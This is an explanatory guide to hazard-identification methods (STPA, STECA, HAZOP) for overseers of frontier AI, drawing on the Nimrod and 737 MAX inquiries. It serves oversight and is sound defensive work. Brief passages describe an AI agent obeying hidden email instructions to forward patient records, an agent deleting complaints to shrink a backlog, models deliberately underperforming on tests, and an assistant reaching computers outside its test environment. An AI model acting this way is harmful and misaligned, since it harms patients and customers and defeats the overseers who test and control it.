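# Finding the hazards a developer has not listed: structured methods for AI overseers without deep model expertise

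## Why checking the developer's own list is not enough

Hazard identification is the search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers do it before they estimate how likely or severe the harm would be, because nobody can estimate the probability of something they have not thought of. Chemical companies, airlines and hospitals have used structured methods for this search for decades. In most of these methods, a team goes through a design or procedure piece by piece and asks how each piece could go wrong.

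The same work now matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which only a few companies build. An overseer is anyone who must judge a system's safety without having built it, such as an official at a regulator, an outside reviewer or a member of a company's board. Most overseers know far less about the model than its developer does, and they usually start from documents the developer wrote.

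Before the review begins, the developer has decided where the system ends and the outside world starts, which hazards to analyse, which tests to run, and which results to put in the file. An overseer can catch a bad test or a faulty inference by reading the file carefully, but nothing in it points to a hazard the developer never thought of.

### The basic terms

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a model that can act through other software, to answer its correspondence. A *loss* is an outcome that the people affected will not accept, such as the theft of patients' records. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when outside conditions are unfavourable. Here, the hazard is that the agent holds the password to the records while it reads emails from strangers. This may cause no harm for months, until somebody sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the records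 and the agent follows them.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the developer might send the agent a thousand emails of this kind and count how often it obeys them. A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. *Misalignment* is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. If the managers tell the agent to reduce the backlog of complaints and it deletes them, it has pursued a smaller backlog instead of the satisfied patients the managers wanted.

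*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. It divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The hospital's supplier, for example, might argue that the agent cannot leak records so long as a member of staff approves every attachment. Typically the developer writes the whole safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides.

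Their sketch of an early safety case for a frontier model makes it easy to see where an unlisted hazard slips through. The objective in the sketch is that the yearly probability of an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below 10^-7, or one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because evaluations show that it crosses none of a set of capability "red lines". Now split the total risk in two (for small probabilities, simple addition is close enough):

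R_total = R_listed + R_unlisted

The evaluations cover only R_listed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the listed hazards together contribute 10^-8 a year, a tenth of the limit, and that the developer has overlooked one hazard that contributes 10^-6 a year. The total is then about ten times the limit, even though every claim about every red line is still true. Testing the listed hazards more rigorously would not change this.

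Buhl and colleagues hold that a developer must justify its thresholds as well as show that the model stays below them. The evidence they list includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, with outside verification. A good safety case therefore contains an argument for its own *completeness*, the share of the real hazards that the analysis has found, but the developer still writes that argument. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that some critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance, and they concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

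### Confirmation and independent review

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of assessment by outsiders. In a *confirmation* assessment, outsiders examine how the developer carried out its own assessments and whether the conclusions follow. They may re-run tests, review the test design, or trace the reasoning from the results to the release decision. In a *robustness* assessment, outsiders test the model's capabilities and safety properties with methods they choose themselves, including attempts to get round its safeguards.

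Confirming a developer's results is useful because outsiders who repeat a test sometimes find errors in the original set-up, or find that a small change in wording changes the result. A good reviewer of test design will ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or a knack for puzzles, and may notice that whole categories of test are missing. Even so, the Forum describes such reviewers as "working within the developer's framework rather than proposing new approaches", so they can find gaps in the developer's plan but still use that plan to decide where to look.

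Robustness assessments come closer to what an overseer needs but still fall short, because the Forum defines them as examinations of safety claims by different methods. A second, better test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon still covers only that hazard. Assessors will sometimes find something new by chance, but nobody has asked them to search for hazards about which the developer makes no claim, and a full independent review includes that search.

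The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from critical thresholds, and that models near or past a threshold might also benefit from robustness assessments. This is a sensible way to ration scarce assessors, but it is circular as a way to find missing hazards, because distance from a threshold is informative only about hazards for which somebody has already set one. On the Forum's account, the developer also engages the assessors and decides when and how deeply they look, unless an overseer has legal powers to insist on more.

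A second search for hazards is worth doing if outsiders sometimes find what the developer missed, even if they are worse at searching overall. They may well be worse, since it is fair to object that developers know their systems best. The Forum makes this point about internal teams, and Buhl and colleagues count it as a merit of safety cases that they draw on the developer's expertise. An outsider starting from scratch would surely miss many hazards that the developer's engineers could quickly list. Two aircraft inquiries give some idea of what it might take to find the hazards that insiders miss.

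### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. All fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, collected in a bay in the lower fuselage, and ignited on a hot-air duct.

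The Nimrod had a safety case, which was complete by 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by that same duct, was both, and the project team later graded it "Tolerable". At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and it deliberately hid from its customer how much remained open. QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

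In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The duct fire was technically on the developer's list, so an honest check of the list would have found it. Someone without technical expertise could have exposed it by asking how many of the hazards were still open, and which ones. This part of the Nimrod case shows only the need for diligence, but there is more to the case.

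The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by Britain's Military Aviation Authority, describes the safety case's errors, and even the most careful reading would have missed several of them. The safety case said the bay had a fire detection and suppression system, but the bay had neither. It said the duct was used only during engine start, but crews used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, though by 2006 the operational aircraft had about one such leak a fortnight. It also left out a hazard that people who worked with the aircraft had already seen. A valve just forward of the bay could expel fuel during refuelling, and the fuel could run back along the fuselage and seep inside.

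Someone reading at a desk cannot tell whether a statement about a fire extinguisher is true. The useful questions here were "Can someone show me the extinguisher in this bay?", "When is this duct hot?" and "Where does the fuel go if a tank overfills, and has anyone ever seen it?" An overseer would have needed a diagram of the aircraft and some curiosity to ask these questions, and the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, to answer them. According to Haddon-Cave, none of those crews and engineers helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

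Haddon-Cave recalled an earlier version of this complaint. A former railway inspector had told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### The 737 MAX and its flight-control software

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

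The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified the aircraft in March 2017. After the crashes, it asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine the certification. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The panel complained that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and too little involvement, so it could not independently assess whether Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS were adequate. The panel did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise. Some of the FAA's engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers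 who did the delegated work.

The FAA knew so little about MCAS, software that could move an airliner's controls, partly because the software changed. Christopher Hart, the panel's chair, wrote in his covering letter that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Boeing did not update some of the certification documents to match, and it updated the hazard assessment inconsistently. The documents that reached the FAA were long and fragmented, and Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function in any of them. During certification, MCAS also disappeared from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of it.

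The 737 MAX was a new version of a design from the 1960s, and a special rule governs which parts of such an aircraft need a new assessment. The panel determined that the parties had followed this rule and that it worked well for discrete changes. But the rule did not require an analysis of how all the changes interacted across the whole aircraft, so a reviewer checking for compliance with it would have had nothing to report. Hart wrote in his letter that as systems grow more complex, compliance with every applicable regulation does not necessarily ensure safety.

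The FAA (2022) later put two features of MCAS at the top of its own list of safety issues. The software relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, and it could reset itself and issue its command again. An overseer who had never heard of MCAS could have begun by asking which functions can move the control surfaces without a pilot's command, and what has changed in each since the developer last assessed its hazards. The natural next questions are what each function does if its sensor is wrong, whether it starts again after the pilot corrects it, what the pilot must do and how quickly, and on which page of the manual the pilot can find this out.

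An overseer can ask these questions without knowing flight-control software, but judging the answers is harder. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would act immediately to relieve them, but the crews of the two aircraft did not. Human-factors specialists are best placed to judge whether ordinary pilots can diagnose a fault in time with several alarms sounding, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had very few of these specialists on its certification staff. An overseer who cannot answer such a question can still turn it into a *challenge*, a specific doubt put to the developer together with a statement of what evidence would settle it. Here the evidence might be simulator trials in which airline crews face a false activation without warning.

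All these questions were written with hindsight. Anyone who knows which duct or sensor mattered can easily write the right question. An overseer in 2004 or 2016 would have had to think of it among hundreds of others, most of which would have revealed nothing important. The two cases are also a biased sample, because nobody holds a public inquiry into a poor review unless an accident follows. They therefore support only the claim that a lack of expertise did not prevent anyone from asking the questions that mattered. Whether an overseer would have thought of those questions in advance depends on how good a method they had for generating them.

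### How AI developers say they identify hazards

Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks are company-wide policies for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these frameworks typically work in two stages. The company first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold linked to severe harm. If it has, the company applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both stages therefore depend on how the company chose the thresholds on its list.

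Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with established risk-management standards in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review hosted by the University of Oxford. They found that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with AI research. The frameworks also cover some of a model's tendencies, such as undermining safeguards or deliberately performing badly on a test. They are less systematic about affordances, meaning the tools, permissions and access a model has in use, and about the setting in which people deploy it. The review cites 2025 editions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks for this finding, so the details may have changed.

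The omission matters in the hospital case because the hazard was a password the agent held at the wrong moment, which no threshold for weapons or self-improvement would catch. An agent with modest abilities could leak the records just as thoroughly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that European guidance for general-purpose models already names affordances and context as sources of risk, and that a profile from the US standards agency NIST adds human behaviour, including misuse. But they write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

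The same difficulty arises earlier, when deciding what counts as part of the system. Customers build frontier models into products alongside software from other suppliers, and Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list these dependencies or to say who is responsible for each connection. This leaves blind spots where one company's system connects to another's.

Published taxonomies of AI risk are one source of a fuller list, but Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning from earlier work by Koessler and Schuett that a taxonomy can give a misleading impression of completeness. Databases of past incidents are another source. Many of them depend on voluntary reports, so they favour events that drew publicity, and they cannot include accidents that have not happened yet. The standards also describe structured team methods from older industries, several of which would suit an overseer. Ziosi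 and colleagues judge that such methods are still comparatively little used in frontier AI. They see a reason for caution because the methods were developed for bounded, predictable systems, and a general-purpose model is neither. They leave this as an open problem, which is a serious one for anyone who hopes to borrow the methods.

Their review covers what companies and researchers have published. A developer may well hold long, thorough hazard workshops that it never describes in public. An overseer can find out by asking who took part in making the list, what method they used, which hazards they considered and dropped, and why. A developer that had written the risk identification report that Buhl and colleagues recommend could use it to answer these questions.

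Reading even a good list can narrow an overseer's thinking. The Military Aviation Authority warns reviewers that it is easy to think only about what someone has already captured and presented, and to neglect issues that nobody has yet identified. An overseer who opens a framework with headings for weapons and self-improvement will tend to think of further hazards under those same headings, so it matters what the overseer writes down before opening it.

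## First step: define the system and the losses before reading the developer's analysis

An overseer who wants an independent list of hazards has to write it before seeing the developer's list. Each reviewer starts alone and writes down the losses that matter, where the system ends, and the hazards inside it. The reviewers then meet to compare their lists. They open the developer's hazard analysis only after that meeting, and look for anything that either side missed.

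To list the hazards of a coding assistant, reviewers still need to know what it does, who will use it and which software it can operate. The overseer can therefore ask the developer for two documents. The first is a plain description of the product and of how the company will decide on its release, which reviewers read straight away. The second contains the risk lists, test plans and results, and reviewers open it only after they have compared notes. The developer's choice of what to describe may influence them a little, but they will not start from a ready-made set of risk categories.

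### Why the developer's list comes last

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment on people who read an incomplete list. The researchers showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can fail, for a car that will not start. The full tree had six branches for specific causes, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Other students did the same with a tree missing three branches.

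Students with the full tree put about 8 failures in 100 under "other" and about 39 under the three branches missing from one of the pruned trees. Students with that pruned tree should therefore have put about 47 under "other", but they put only about twice as many there as the full-tree group did and assigned most of the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, people with a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. In the notation of the previous section, a short list led people to underestimate R_unlisted and so lowered their estimate of R_total.

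Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. However, a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they too failed to correct fully for what was missing. If that holds for AI, an overseer who knows little about models has more to gain than an engineer from reading the list last.

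The car experiments measured how much trouble people attributed to unlisted causes. Nobody asked the students to look for the missing branches, and people told to look might do better. But the precaution adds little work, because the reviewers will read the developer's list anyway and only the order changes.

Reviewers can also influence each other. Western Australia's Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety warns of this in *Human factors in the HAZOP process*, its advice on hazard and operability studies, in which teams meet to look for hazards in chemical plants. It describes groupthink, in which people agree to keep the peace, and authority bias, in which they trust an expert regardless of what the expert says. It adds that some people think creatively only when they have time alone.

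Two sets of experiments on software inspection support working alone. Adam Porter of the University of Maryland compared teams that read a document individually and then met with teams that replaced the meeting with a second individual reading. His subjects were 21 graduate students in 1995 and 27 professional developers in 1996. The teams without meetings found more defects, entirely because the second reading found more new defects than the meeting did. Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, studied 24 groups of three. Meetings took more effort and found no more defects, but they were better at eliminating false alarms.

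A software defect is easier to confirm than a hazard, so these results apply only roughly to hazards. They do suggest that reviewers should think of hazards before the meeting and use the meeting to sort them. The group should keep a hazard that only one person listed unless someone can write down why it is mistaken.

The main drawback is the time this step takes. Three reviewers who each spend a day alone use three working days before reading any of the developer's analysis. Much of what they write will repeat that analysis, and some will be irrelevant because the company has already dealt with it. An overseer in a hurry could cut the solitary work to two hours and still have a dated record of what each person thought of unaided. The overlap between the lists can later help estimate how many hazards everyone missed.

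### An invented release decision

Suppose a company has built a coding assistant, a model that can write software and run it on a customer's computer. Over two weeks, a cyber team tests whether the assistant can break into computer networks, and a biology team tests whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluation lead plans the work and summarizes the results in ten pages.

On the Monday after the tests end, a release committee reads the summary and decides whether to release the assistant, release it with restrictions, or delay. A product team carries out the decision. A training team keeps improving the assistant throughout these two weeks.

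### Drawing the boundary

The overseer must decide what counts as part of this system. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) puts this decision in the first step of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding how each decision or command in a system could be unsafe. Everything outside the system is the environment, which can affect the system but which the analyst does not search for hazards.

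The narrowest system boundary includes only the model, with text going in and text coming out. This is enough for analyzing what information the assistant can provide, but it leaves out everything the assistant can access or change. An analysis within this boundary would miss the hazard in the hospital example, where an agent has a password while reading strangers' emails, because a model by itself has no passwords.

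A wider boundary takes in the model's tools: the programs it can run, its accounts, its network access and the filters on its output. This boundary includes the password but still leaves out the people. Leveson points out in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among parts of a system even when no part has failed. Suppose the cyber team tests the assistant properly, the evaluation lead reports the scores accurately, and the committee makes a sensible decision based on them. But the training team has since produced a better version, and the product team releases that one. Although everyone did their job, customers receive an assistant that nobody tested. A reviewer who looks only at the model and its tools has no reason to ask about this.

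The widest of the three boundaries adds the staff and procedures. It lets a reviewer see the swapped version, but the model becomes one component among many, and the reviewer can spend a whole day on the organisation chart without asking what the assistant can do. This boundary still leaves out customers, attackers and the makers of other software. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) draws its boundary around a whole AI developer and deliberately keeps its model of the developer coarse, because a full one would have been too dense to use.

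An overseer judging a release should normally choose the widest boundary, because people make the decision under review. Narrower boundaries are useful afterwards for examining one part more closely.

### Losses and hazards

The boundary limits where reviewers look for hazards, but it should not limit whose losses count. Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses from the developer's point of view: intellectual property, ethical standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's own code and infrastructure. Nobody dies in any of them. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes, and defend it on the ground that mixing the company's losses with society's would make the analysis too diffuse. That may be reasonable for a company studying itself. An overseer acts for the people outside, so the losses in the invented example are theirs:

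- People die or fall seriously ill because someone used the assistant to make a biological weapon.
- Hospitals, power companies or other essential services stop working because someone used the assistant to attack them.
- Customers lose data or money because of something the assistant did on their computers.

For everyone except the company, theft of the model is a hazard rather than a loss, because it gives a copy of the assistant to people who can remove its safeguards. This list of losses therefore leaves it out, although the company would certainly include it in its own.

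With the widest boundary, a first list of hazards might also include these:

- The assistant has a dangerous capability, and the safeguards around it are too weak for that capability.
- The release committee believes that the assistant is less capable than it is.
- Customers use a version that nobody tested.
- The assistant holds passwords or permissions that its task does not require.
- During the tests, the assistant can reach computers outside the test.
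- After release, nobody can withdraw the assistant quickly.

The items about weak safeguards, excess permissions and slow withdrawal resemble entries in Carlucci and colleagues' list of eight hazards. An overseer can write them down without knowing machine learning.

Each item describes a state of the system, not its cause. The committee's false belief has dozens of possible causes, such as "the biology team ran out of time", and the later steps search for them. Leaving causes out keeps the list short enough to check. It also makes each hazard easy to restate as a requirement, such as "customers use only versions that the test teams have tested", and the overseer can ask the company to show that it meets that requirement.

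### Actors and information flows

The last thing to write down is who directs whom, and what they learn in return. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, set out the vocabulary. A *controller* is a person, organisation or algorithm that can make decisions to control something else, the *controlled process*. A *control action* is a decision or command that passes from the controller to the process, and *feedback* is the information that comes back. For the invented company, a reviewer might draw up this table from the plain description:

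| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lead | Sets the test plan and the deadline | Cyber and biology teams | Scores and test logs |
| Cyber and biology teams | Run the tests | The assistant | Its answers and actions |
| Training team | Changes the assistant | The assistant | Scores, once the tests end |
| Release committee | Releases, restricts or delays | Product team | None described |
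| Product team | Sets tools, permissions and filters | The assistant in customers' hands | Usage logs and complaints |

The committee bases its decision on the evaluation lead's summary, but the description includes no way for the committee to learn how the release turned out. The product team sees the complaints, but nobody has to pass them on. The training team can change the assistant during the tests, but no row shows anyone telling the testers. These are gaps in the description, and the company may have filled all of them in practice, but the overseer can ask about each one.

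### STECA: working from published documents

Some overseers have only what the developer has published. System-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) works with documents of this kind. Fleming and Leveson designed it for systems that do not exist yet, when engineers have only a *concept of operations*, a prose account of who will do what (*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, 2015).

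The analyst names the losses and hazards, then goes through the document passage by passage. What is the subject of this passage? Does it give commands, carry them out, receive them, or report on the result? The answers go into a diagram or table like the one above, and the analyst then checks three things:

- **Responsibilities.** Somebody must be responsible for preventing each hazard, and no other goal may conflict with that responsibility.
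- **Complete loops.** Each controller needs a suitable goal, the power to act, and feedback about what happened.
- **Coordination.** Where two controllers direct the same process, their commands may clash, or they may hold different beliefs about its state.

Fleming and Leveson tried this on a plan for US air traffic in which aircraft would follow agreed paths through space and time. The plan required air traffic controllers to keep each aircraft on its path and to keep aircraft apart. These goals conflict when another aircraft strays across the path, because ordering an aircraft back to its path could then bring the two too close together. The plan did not rule this out, so Fleming and Leveson added a requirement that separation take precedence. They also noticed that a pilot could receive approved paths from both air traffic control and the airline. One of their remedies was for the airline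 to stop negotiating paths for flights already under way.

A conventional early analysis of the same plan had listed "Human error" as the cause of one hazard, a label that fits many accidents but doesn't help prevent them. Fleming and Leveson conclude that STECA identifies many more types of scenario. However, they invented the method, and their paper compares selected examples rather than counting everything each analysis found. In *Deriving safety constraints for integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Urano later used STECA to draft safety constraints for drones, partly to help establish rules for them.

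### Applying STECA to frontier AI companies

Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA to frontier AI in June 2026. Their scenario is a company whose own staff use an AI coding agent on the company's software. The danger they studied is that people can no longer check, halt or reverse the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled a generic developer, and since no developer publishes a concept of operations, they wrote one from public sources. They sorted these sources into four tiers:

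1. companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards (the documents that describe a model and its tests);
2. laws in force, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act;
3. research on how monitoring and oversight work in practice;
4. investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts.

The analysis had two passes. In the first, Carlucci and colleagues used only the first two tiers to build the control model. They marked each element as stated, implied or absent, and derived requirements the arrangement must meet to make sense. In the second, they used the other two tiers to judge whether each requirement was met, violated or unknown. Where the whole industry takes a practice for granted, they assumed it existed and asked who was in charge of it, rather than counting the silence as a gap.

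The first pass produced a control model of 21 rows and a list of about 50 incomplete or inconsistent points. The public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement, and most doubts there were about whether a stated measure was sufficient. For example, a person might review a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ended, and by then the agent could have done a great deal.

The documents were much thinner on who is in charge. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

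- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model's use when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The documents described mechanisms that enforce rules, such as sandboxes (closed environments that limit what the agent can reach) and lists of permitted commands, but did not identify who writes the rules.

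Carlucci and colleagues also found that a named executive could widen deployment, by allowing temporary internal use before a full audit, but that nobody had matching authority to narrow it. Another row of their table weakens this finding, because it gives the same executive "scaling decisions", which include restricting the scope of deployment. But clearly nobody is assigned the power to pull back a model already in use. The table also lists no feedback to the executive about how an early deployment is going.

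They also applied STPA and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to the same company. These methods pointed to delayed interventions and to safeguards that weaken gradually through ordinary use.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in published papers may not be a gap in practice, because a company may well have somebody in charge of pausing a model and not have published the fact. Their developer is also a composite, so a gap in it may not appear in any real company's documents. They add that other analysts would plausibly draw a different structure and find different hazards. Nobody has yet checked the 50 or so points against a company's internal arrangements, so the proportion that are real problems is unknown. The analysts also knew the field well, and a board member working alone might find fewer.

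An overseer with access to the company can settle many such points quickly. Suppose the invented company's published policy contains the sentence "Access will be restricted if new risks emerge." An analyst using STECA first asks about the subject of the sentence, and this one doesn't name who will restrict access. The overseer can ask who has the authority, what information would prompt them to use it, and how long it would take on a Sunday. If the company replies that the head of security can restrict access within an hour, the gap was only in the document, and the overseer can ask to see a drill.

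## Second step: question each stage of the process with guide words

The overseer now has a list of hazards, such as the release committee underestimating the assistant's capabilities. The next step is to work out how each hazard could arise. Chemical engineers do this with a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, in which a team checks a design part by part against a fixed set of prompts called *guide words*.

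Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s, when plants were growing quickly and some new ones worked badly. Crawley (2018) recalls in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* that ICI abandoned one of them within six months of starting it up.

### How a HAZOP works

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) give the steps in roughly this order:

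1. Divide the process into parts. In a chemical plant, a part is usually a pipe or a vessel.
2. State what the part should do, which engineers call its *design intent*.
3. Apply a guide word to get a *deviation*, a way of departing from the intent. NO applied to flow gives "no flow".
4. Ask what could cause the deviation, and what would follow from it.
5. Ask which safeguards already exist and whether they are enough.
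6. If they are not, record an action and name the person responsible for it.
7. Repeat with the next guide word, then with the next part, and finally review the process as a whole.

The guidelines include an example from an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from dirty solvent. The team applies REVERSE to the flow through the condenser, which turns kerosene vapour back into liquid. One possible cause is that the equipment cools after a shutdown and sucks air in through a vent. The air could corrode the equipment, or form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start-up. The design has no safeguard against this, so the team asks the design engineer to consider using nitrogen to keep the air out. Low flow into the plant is harmless because the existing controls can handle it, so the team moves on.

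The team does not design the nitrogen system during the meeting. The New South Wales Department of Planning advises teams to use the meeting to find problems and leave difficult solutions for later. It also advises them to record safeguards that work, so that nobody removes one a few years later without knowing what it was for.

There are seven basic guide words, and Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* adds others for timing and order. The examples here apply them to a hospital instruction: "At noon, the nurse checks the chart, gives the patient one tablet and records it."

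| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Nothing intended happens | The patient gets no tablet |
| MORE | There is too much of something | The patient gets two tablets |
| LESS | There is too little of something | The patient gets half a tablet |
| AS WELL AS | Something else happens too | The patient also gets a drug that reacts with the tablet |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | The nurse gives the tablet but does not record it |
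| REVERSE | The opposite happens | The nurse gives a drug with the opposite effect |
| OTHER THAN | Something quite different happens | Another patient gets the tablet |
| EARLY, LATE | The timing is wrong | The patient gets the tablet at ten, or at three |
| BEFORE, AFTER | The order is wrong | The nurse gives the tablet before checking the chart |

Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, says the standard guide words can generate any conceivable deviation. This is true, but OTHER THAN alone covers almost everything by definition. The team still has to think of each specific deviation, such as a different patient, and in practice teams miss a good deal.

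HAZOP teams also find important hazards. Crawley describes a 1984 HAZOP of drilling on the Clyde oil platform, in which the team realised that a surge of gas could blow out a liquid seal, so the designers made the seal deeper. On the Deepwater Horizon rig, gas later blew out a seal of this kind and escaped into the drilling area. Crawley advocates HAZOP and is likely to remember its successes, but in this case the team did identify a specific physical fault by reviewing the design.

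### Who has to be in the room

A HAZOP team usually has five to eight members. For a new chemical plant, the New South Wales Department of Planning suggests an independent chair, the engineers who designed the process, electrical systems and controls, and the manager who will run the plant. At least one member needs the authority to approve expensive changes. *HAZOP*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS safety guidance, also calls for a team with substantial experience of the system.

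*HAZOP Failure* (Feltoe, 2013) describes good leaders as experts in the HAZOP process who rely on the team for knowledge of the design. They also need enough stamina to give the last guide word as much care as the first. Crawley wants leaders to notice when somebody frowns or shakes their head, and to bring that person into the discussion. He thinks leaders should not name hazards themselves, even ones they have seen before, because the team may then lose its motivation to look.

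So a person who knows little about AI models could lead a HAZOP of how a company tests them, but only with training. The New South Wales guidelines warn that their outline is not enough for a group that has never done a HAZOP. Most overseers would do better to bring in a trained leader and join the team to challenge the others. Primatech recommends including a devil's advocate and a senior engineer who has never worked on the process, because people who all know a process well tend to make the same assumptions about it. A board member can be the devil's advocate but probably not the senior engineer.

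For the invented company, the session might include eight people: the trained leader, a recorder, the overseer, the evaluation lead, and one person each from the cyber, biology, training and product teams.

Primatech also asserts, without evidence, that a team working together produces a more complete review than its members would separately. The software-inspection experiments suggest otherwise, so each member should first spend an hour applying the guide words alone.

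### The release example, stage by stage

Haugen and Rausand describe a version of the method for procedures. The team breaks the work into steps, states the intention of each, and applies the guide words to those intentions. The cyber team's work on the coding assistant has five stages. One of them is *elicitation*, the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give. Their intentions might be:

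- **Choose tasks:** cover every serious way the assistant could help someone attack a computer network.
- **Elicit:** draw out the best performance that a determined user could get.
- **Run:** try every task on the version that customers will receive, inside a closed environment.
- **Score:** judge every attempt correctly, against a standard that the company fixed in advance.
- **Report:** tell the committee, before it meets, what the results are and how far to trust them.

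Like the company, the deviations and questions in this table are invented.

| Stage | Guide word | Deviation | Question for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks | NO | No task covers one kind of attack | Which kinds of attack did you not test, and who decided that? |
| Choose tasks | PART OF | The tasks cover breaking in but not staying hidden afterwards | Which steps of a real attack are missing from the tasks? |
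| Elicit | LESS | The assistant gets fewer attempts or tools than users will have | How many attempts did it get at each task, and with which tools? |
| Elicit | OTHER THAN | The assistant refuses the task instead of attempting it | When it failed, had it tried, or had it refused? |
| Run | OTHER THAN | The team tests a version that customers will not receive | What has changed in the assistant since the tests began? |
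| Run | AS WELL AS | The assistant also reaches computers outside the test | What could it connect to, and who checked? |
| Run | PART OF | Some attempts crash and nobody repeats them | How many attempts crashed, and how did you count them? |
| Score | REVERSE | The scorer marks a successful attack as a failure | Has a person read a sample of the failures? |
| Score | AFTER | The company sets the danger level after seeing the scores | On what date did you write down the score that would stop a release? |
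| Report | MORE | The summary sounds more certain than the results allow | How many tasks and attempts lie behind each figure? |
| Report | PART OF | The summary leaves out the testers' doubts | What would the testers have added if they had more space? |
| Report | LATE | A team's results arrive after the committee has met | What will the committee do on Monday if some results are missing? |

An overseer can ask these questions without understanding how a model works, and some of the answers could change the decision. For example, a model that refuses to write an attack may score the same as one that cannot write it, but only the first model is dangerous if a user later finds a way round the refusals.

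The table uses only twelve of the 55 possible pairs, which come from applying eleven guide words (seven basic ones and four for timing and order) to five stages. Some of the remaining pairs make little sense, but others would lead to further questions. For example, applying EARLY to running the tests might lead someone to ask whether the cyber team started before the assistant's tools were ready.

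The team then takes each deviation through the remaining steps. Take LESS applied to elicitation, and suppose that the assistant breaks into a certain test network on 5% of its attempts. If the team gives it one attempt, it will probably fail and look harmless. A user who tries 20 times will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

provided that each attempt is independent of the others. The record might read:

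- **Cause:** each attempt takes several hours, and the cyber team had only two weeks.
- **Consequence:** the release committee believes that the assistant is less capable than it is.
- **Safeguard:** none.
- **Action:** the cyber team repeats the failed tasks 20 times each, with the tools that customers will have, before the committee meets.

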